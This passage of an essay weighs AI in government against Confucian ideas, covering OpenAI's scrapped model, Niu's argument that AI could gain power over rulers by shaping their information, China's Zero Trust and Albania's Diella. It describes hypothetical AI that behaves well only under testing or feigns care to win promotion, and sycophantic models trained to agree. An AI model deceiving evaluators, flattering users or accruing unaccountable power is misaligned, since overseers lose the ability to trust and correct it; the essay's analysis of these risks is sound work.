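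The tests also caught a model that behaved badly while OpenAI was watching, but they could not have caught the more dangerous kind, which behaves well only for the tests. Asianet Newsable adds that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and said that the documents the model produces follow users' directions more closely. Further training may have made the new model more trustworthy, but it could also have made the model better at passing tests, much as men who failed the examinations in imperial China studied what the examiners liked before trying again.

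### What ten good years are worth

GPT-6.1 Astra also shows why people should ask which system's record they are looking at, since it was not good enough to release even though its predecessor was. If the AI candidate's owner updated it as often as OpenAI updates its models, several dozen systems may have governed the province in turn over the ten years. The latest might have been in office for only a few weeks, far less than the seven years that were too few for Yi.

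Even if the system stayed the same throughout, the people would not know whether they had a candidate that cares about them or one that governs well because that is how to get national power. Suppose they begin by thinking the two equally likely, and that the caring candidate would produce ten good years 95% of the time and the ambitious one 90% of the time. Ten good years would then raise the probability that they have the caring one from 50% to only about 51%, because both motives lead to nearly the same conduct.

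People in the province could learn more from occasions when the candidate could have favoured its owner and had no reason to expect anyone to check. Investigators might look at contracts too small for an audit, or complaints from a village with no newspaper. Suppose, for illustration, that the caring candidate would pass such an investigation 95% of the time and the ambitious one only 30% of the time. A clean result would then raise the probability that the candidate is the caring one from 50% to 76%. A very capable pretender might behave well even in these cases. Still, people could learn more about the candidate's character from a few hundred obscure decisions than from the province's growth rate.

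Mencius considers whether a long pretence of virtue can become real. In passage 7A30, he says that Yao and Shun were humane by nature, while the five hegemons, powerful lords who dominated the Zhou states, only borrowed humaneness. But he asks how anyone can know that humaneness isn't a person's own if he has borrowed it for a long time and never given it back. A farmer who received relief grain on time for ten years benefited equally whichever candidate sent it.

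This is a good reason to let the candidate continue in the province, where human officials can still overrule and replace it, but a poor reason to put it in charge of the country. If the candidate feigned humaneness to win promotion, it could stop once nobody could demote it. The people would find out only then, when they could no more dismiss it than Kong Juxin's herd could dismiss its herdsman.

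## AI in the position of an official: imperial chief ministers, China and Albania

An AI candidate that stayed in its province, with human officials able to overrule and replace it, would be in the position of an imperial minister rather than an emperor. China and Albania have already given AI systems official work of this more limited kind. Both governments wanted to reduce corruption, and the usual argument for using a machine is that it has no greed and no family to enrich.

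### The incorruptibility argument

Zhe Chen's *Machine Ruling* (2015) gives an early version of this argument. Chen, a researcher at Northeastern University in China, writes that machines lack greed, fear, selfishness, deceit and short-sightedness, and so would make fairer decisions than people. Chen adds that a country governed by machines would not depend on the character of its leader and would need fewer layers of officials. A human manager can supervise a few dozen people at most, so governments pass orders down through many officials, each of whom can hide information or favour his friends. One system could deal with everybody directly, and its experience would not be lost when it was replaced.

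The proposed system consists of many software agents. Some make policy, others carry it out, and each person has an agent that arranges her day and monitors her. A separate module holds the system's ethics and goals, and a checker corrects or shuts down any agent that departs from them. People write the first agents and goals. After that, the system creates, changes and destroys its own agents.

All these safeguards are part of the system they are supposed to restrain. Anyone who altered the goals would corrupt every agent at once, and the checker would then enforce the altered goals. Zhe Chen lists giving the agents "correct" ethics among the technical challenges and expects engineers to solve it, but the case for machine rule depends on that solution.

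A dishonest firm could win a contract from a machine by bribing the engineer who maintains it, the clerk who enters the data, or the committee that writes the rules for awarding the contract. This would work even though the machine wants nothing and so cannot be bribed itself.

Chinese emperors tried the same idea with eunuchs, whom they trusted with palace business partly because a eunuch could not father sons to enrich or put on the throne. Some adopted sons and grew rich anyway. Others became powerful by controlling what the emperor heard, which they could do whether or not they were greedy.

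### Ministers between the emperor and the facts

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026), of Northern Arizona University, draws on three episodes from Chinese history to argue that AI could gain power over governments without rebelling, as imperial ministers gained it over emperors. The ruler would keep the formal right to decide, but the practical ability to govern would pass to the minister or AI that prepared his decisions.

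In 207 BCE Zhao Gao, chancellor to the Second Emperor of Qin, was planning a revolt and wanted to know whether the court would obey him. He presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Everyone could see it was a deer, but some officials kept quiet and others said it was a horse. Zhao Gao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted, which terrified the rest and made it dangerous to tell the emperor the truth.

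Niu compares this to training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters like agreement, the model learns to agree, even with false statements. A governor who asks such a model to summarise the evidence on a dam she supports may get a summary that favours it. The comparison is helpful but inexact. The model behaves like the courtiers who said "horse", and the raters have Zhao Gao's role, though they never meant to punish honesty. Since there is no scheming chancellor to dismiss, the governor needs a model whose trainers rewarded it for disagreeing when the evidence contradicted the user.

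After the An Lushan rebellion (755–763), the Tang emperors wanted to send orders to their generals faster than the regular bureaucracy could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and they did not always need to falsify anything to influence his decisions. For example, if a report of famine reached him only after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect that decision.

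Many AI systems sort documents in a similar way before they answer a question. Software turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, measures how close each document is to the question, and gives the model only the closest few. Suppose a governor asks about "irrigation performance" and a villager has written that the ditch by her house is dry. The software may rank the letter too low for the model to see it. The governor can check the documents the model's summary cites, but she won't know the letter exists.

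In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor, whose abridged *Mencius* left out the passages on deposing rulers, abolished the office of chief minister to concentrate power in himself. This left the throne with more documents than one man could answer. Grand secretaries came to read them and attach a slip with a suggested reply to each. The emperor could approve the suggestion in red ink or write his own reply. He could approve it in a moment, but to reject it he had to work through the problem himself. Niu quotes the official history of the Ming, which records that the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

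Busy officials are tempted to accept a fluent AI draft in the same way. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented, because accepting the draft was much easier than looking up each case. Niu adds that officials also have reason to follow the system to avoid blame. An official who overrides it and turns out to be wrong has to explain why she ignored it, while one who follows it can point to its good record.

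Niu seems to overstate how much power the drafts gave the secretaries. Zhang Juzheng, the strongest of them, ran the government while the Wanli Emperor was a boy. After Zhang died in 1582, the emperor took away his honours and seized his family's property. Wanli later left many documents unanswered for years, and no secretary's draft could make him act. Still, he had many officials eager to denounce Zhang. A governor would find it harder to resist her AI system if all her other information came from copies of it.

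### Fewer failures or fewer reports

If Niu is right, an efficient digital government may look safe because it deals with complaints before the public hears of them. Niu looked for signs of this in ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024, using the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures of AI. Niu compared each country with itself over time to see whether the database recorded fewer incidents after the country's online public services improved on a United Nations index.

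| Outcome | Estimated effect of better online services | Standard error | Country-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any incident recorded that year | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 |
| The same outcome, in a different statistical model (log-odds) | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 |
| Incidents per million people (logarithm) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 |

The first estimate means that a rise of 0.1 in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident. It is significant only at the looser 10% level. The second estimate is significant at the usual 5% level but uses only six countries, because the model has to drop any country that had incidents in every year or in none. The third is close to zero. Niu presents it as the effect on the number of incidents once at least one has come to light, but it uses the same 80 country-years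 as the first, including some with no incidents.

Niu does not conclude that digital governments hide their failures. A government that solves problems early and one that hides them would both have few recorded failures, and these data cannot be used to tell them apart. The association is also weaker than the word "systematically" in Niu's abstract suggests. The test is indirect, because the database includes failures by private companies and the index measures online services rather than officials' use of AI.

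Two scandals that Niu describes are better evidence that a record with no visible problems can conceal serious harm. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Case officers could review the files in theory, but in practice a flagged family could hardly clear its name. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts automatically and left welfare recipients to prove that they didn't owe the money. Both countries ranked high for digital government, and in both the harm built up for a long time before an official inquiry exposed it.

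Niu wants AI systems in government to record which documents they left out and why. Officials would have to pause and inspect the evidence before approving an important decision. Evaluators independent of the developers could block a system's release, and every important recommendation would come with a written case against it. This last rule would make remonstrance routine, so it would no longer depend on a brave minister. But an official with two hundred drafts to approve in a day would soon initial the case against each one without considering it. The rules could work only if the government also gave officials fewer decisions to make.

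### Zero Trust

One Chinese AI system, which its researchers called Zero Trust, did the work of a censor, watching other officials for misconduct. Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reports in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (2019) that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies developed it.

Zero Trust could search more than 150 protected government databases and map an official's relationships with family and friends. It looked for unusual events, such as a jump in someone's savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in a relative's name. It then estimated how likely the event was to involve corruption and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set level. It could also check satellite images to see whether a village had received the road the government paid for. Disciplinary officials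 had trained it by spending many hours labelling suspicious patterns in old data.

Since 2012, Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials committing offences such as embezzlement, nepotism and misuse of public funds. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The system operated in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area. The developers had chosen poor and remote places to avoid provoking powerful officials.

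By 2019 several local governments had stopped using it anyway, including Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan province. One researcher said they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Elsewhere, officials objected that no law or regulation authorised a computer to open sensitive databases. The researchers had little or no hope of extending the system to the whole country.

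The suggestion in the article's headline that Zero Trust was too efficient for its own good is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from people who worked on the system, and the local governments did not answer questions. The 8,721 officials it caught, in about 1% of the country, are about 0.6% of the estimated 1.4 million party members and government employees China had disciplined since 2012. This doesn't show that the system worked badly, since remote counties may have fewer officials to catch, but it isn't evidence of extraordinary efficiency either. The article also gives no figure for honest officials whom the system wrongly suspected.

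Lan, Zhu and Liu (2021), in *The Rule of Virtue*, offer a Confucian standard for judging such systems. Qin Zhu's theses on AI as a tool were discussed earlier alongside Bell and Wang. Lan, Zhu and Liu accept government by technical experts only if the experts have superior virtue as well as ability, and the systems they build help society to improve morally. They recognise that surveillance can protect people and dehumanise them at the same time.

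A Confucian could admire Zero Trust for giving officials a chance to correct themselves. Zhang Yi, a disciplinary official in Hunan, said that its purpose was to "save" officials at an early stage of corruption. A superior could speak to them before they did anything worse. But Mencius admired rulers whose errors and corrections everyone could see, and these warnings happened inside the bureaucracy.

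Confucius also said that if you lead people with regulations and punishments, they will try to avoid the punishments but have no sense of shame (*Analects* 2.3). An official who stays honest because a computer checks his bank statements may steal as soon as the computer is turned off, though the people of Mayang would still benefit while it was on.

Zero Trust's use of family records is harder for a Confucian to accept. When a governor boasted of a man so upright that he had testified against his father for stealing a sheep, Confucius replied that in his country fathers and sons covered for each other, and that this was uprightness (*Analects* 13.18). Zero Trust treats a son's new car as evidence against his father. Yet corrupt officials often hide money with their relatives, so a system that ignored families would miss much of the corruption it was built to find. A fair compromise might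 be to let the system examine relatives' property and contracts but not their private conversations.

Zero Trust was more answerable than its name suggests. It was poor at explaining why it had flagged an official, so people had to check its findings, and Zhang said that humans always made the final decision. Its weakness was that the local governments it monitored could remove it, much as an emperor could dismiss a censor who criticised him. The villagers whose road money had disappeared had no say. The objection that no law authorised the system may have been self-serving, but it was a good one. Huang Zongxi would probably have wanted a law that authorised the system and prevented the officials it monitored from shutting it down.

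China has since returned to the idea in a narrower form. According to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, the National Development and Reform Commission and seven other agencies issued guidelines for using AI to find irregularities in tender documents, monitor the committees that judge bids, and look for signs of bid-rigging. Investigators in Zhejiang province had already used such a lead to catch Feng Jiang, an administrator of state-owned assets. He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe committee members, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

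A local investigator explained that his agency could not look at every project, but could follow up leads from the data step by step. This use of AI is fairly easy to defend, because a system's inability to explain why it flagged a project matters less if people then have to find evidence that a court can examine.

### The party as sage-king

Anti-corruption software is a small part of China's plans for AI. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, explain the larger plans through the sage-king, the ideal ruler whose wisdom and virtue restore society to an ancient harmony. In their account, the sage is the party leadership and AI is one of its instruments. This gives a machine no claim to rule, which fits Bell and Wang's view that machines should serve.

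Liu and Tan's main evidence is how China's leaders make policy. The Politburo holds regular study sessions at which professors and other experts lecture on subjects such as AI, and the party presents this as the lifelong learning that Confucians expect of rulers. Private entrepreneurs rarely appear at these sessions. Liu and Tan connect their absence to the traditional belief that merchants put profit before virtue and so should not govern. They also quote the government's 2017 AI plan, under which the technology would detect changes in "group cognition" and help keep society stable.

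The theory is hard to test because it is unclear what it would rule out. Liu and Tan find the same sage-king logic in policies as different as Mao's mass campaigns, the market reforms that followed and today's emphasis on national security.

They seem more likely to be right when they say that Chinese citizens judge the government mainly by results, such as growth, order and better public services, and less by its procedures. If so, Niu's warning is especially relevant to China. Leaders who base their right to rule on results need to know what those results are. If an AI system collected the statistics, summarised them and drafted the annual report, an error that made the country look prosperous would also make its leaders look legitimate, and they would have little reason to look for it.

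To show public support for state-led technology, Liu and Tan cite a survey in which about 80% of respondents approved of China's social credit system, a set of schemes that reward people and firms for trustworthy behaviour and penalise them for breaking rules. This doesn't show whether people would accept AI in place of officials, because officials run the social credit system. A shopper who is glad it punishes dishonest traders may still want a person to hear her appeal if it punishes her. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a government scheme to a stranger.

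A more useful survey would describe a specific decision, such as the refusal of a pension. It would ask respondents how they would feel about the decision if an official had made it or, for a separate group, if a machine had, with and without a right of appeal to a person. Even a large majority in favour of the machine would fall short of what Mencius described, because the people who went to Shun had lived under his administration for 28 years.

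### Diella, minister for public procurement

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include an AI minister called Diella, which means "sun". Diella, which appeared as a woman in traditional dress, had started that year as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people obtain official documents. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα: Διόρισε ρομπότ - υπουργό για τη διαχείριση δημοσίων συμβάσεων*, Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption. The government did not explain how people would supervise it or stop anyone from manipulating it.

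MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes Rama as saying that Diella "never sleeps", needs no pay and has no personal interests. Zhe Chen makes the same argument. Albania had good reasons to try an AI official. Its public procurement had produced many scandals, and it hoped to join the European Union by 2030, which required it to show progress against corruption. Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on corruption at King's College London, thought the idea was worth exploring if it could serve that goal.

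Diella has the title of minister but a weaker legal status. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional. The presidential decree on the new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", so he answers for Diella.

Diella's powers also seem much smaller than Rama promised. MIR Online reports that the government would not hand procurement over to Diella entirely. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, says the government hopes to introduce AI in procurement by the autumn of the following year. By mid-November 2026 Diella had presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent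 të ri virtual* reports that Rama had also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work beside it in the new system. None of these announcements mentions a contract that Diella had awarded by itself, so on this evidence it was closer to a government spokesman than to a minister.

### The agency behind the minister

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs e-Albania. Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime are now investigating the agency. Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία* (2026) reports that they are examining 19 of its tenders, together worth about €59 million, to see whether any were rigged to favour particular companies.

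A court issued a warrant for the businessman Ergys Agasi in December 2025, and the police caught him on 26 August 2026. The agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were under house arrest for a time. Delibashi's house arrest ended on 24 March 2026, according to Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI*, and Karçanaj later had to report to the prosecutors. In September a court suspended the head of Albania's intelligence service, Vlora Hyseni, in connection with the case and put her under house arrest on suspicion of helping a suspect and revealing secrets, according to Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026). The prosecutors have seized assets worth €40 million from Karçanaj, Agasi and three other people, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*.

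Agasi, Karçanaj and Delibashi deny the charges. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which reports on the work of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, points out that the agency under investigation created the minister who was supposed to fight corruption. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further than the charges and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. But Rama may have sincerely wanted cleaner tenders and given the work to an agency that had a problem of its own.

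The allegations still seriously weaken the incorruptibility argument, because an incorruptible machine might not have prevented what the prosecutors describe. They say that officials favoured certain companies by setting unlawful criteria for the tenders. If Diella had scored the bids, it would have applied those criteria and chosen the same companies. Prosecutors also say that members of the group threatened rival bidders to make them withdraw their appeals. A machine that assesses only the documents it receives might treat such a withdrawal as voluntary.

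### Who should return the herd

Confucius said that if he were given a government to run, he would first correct names, because affairs go wrong when words do not fit the facts (*Analects* 13.3). "Minister" is the wrong name for a system that awards no contracts and cannot be held accountable for them. The name also does some harm, because people may believe that an incorruptible minister has taken charge of procurement and pay less attention to the human officials who still write the criteria and sign the contracts.

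The builders' character also matters more when a machine has none. By Lan and colleagues' standard, Albania should have chosen the people who built and ran Diella for their honesty as well as their technical skill. The charges may be false, but a government that wanted a trustworthy system could have asked an agency that runs no tenders to supervise it.

Niu's proposed record of omissions would be particularly useful here. For each tender, the government could publish who wrote the criteria, which bidders the system rejected and why, and which appeals bidders withdrew. Losing companies, journalists and prosecutors could then look for patterns, such as one firm's rivals always giving up a week before the decision. The agency that runs Diella should not keep this record.

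Mencius told Kong Juxin that an official who cannot care for his people should give up his post, just as a herdsman should return a herd he cannot feed. The same standard applies to Diella. If it cannot stop anyone from rigging a tender, it should not hold an office that exists to prevent this. But Diella cannot feel that it is failing or resign, so Rama would have to act for it, either by giving procurement to someone with the power to clean it up or by telling the public that he is in charge of it himself.
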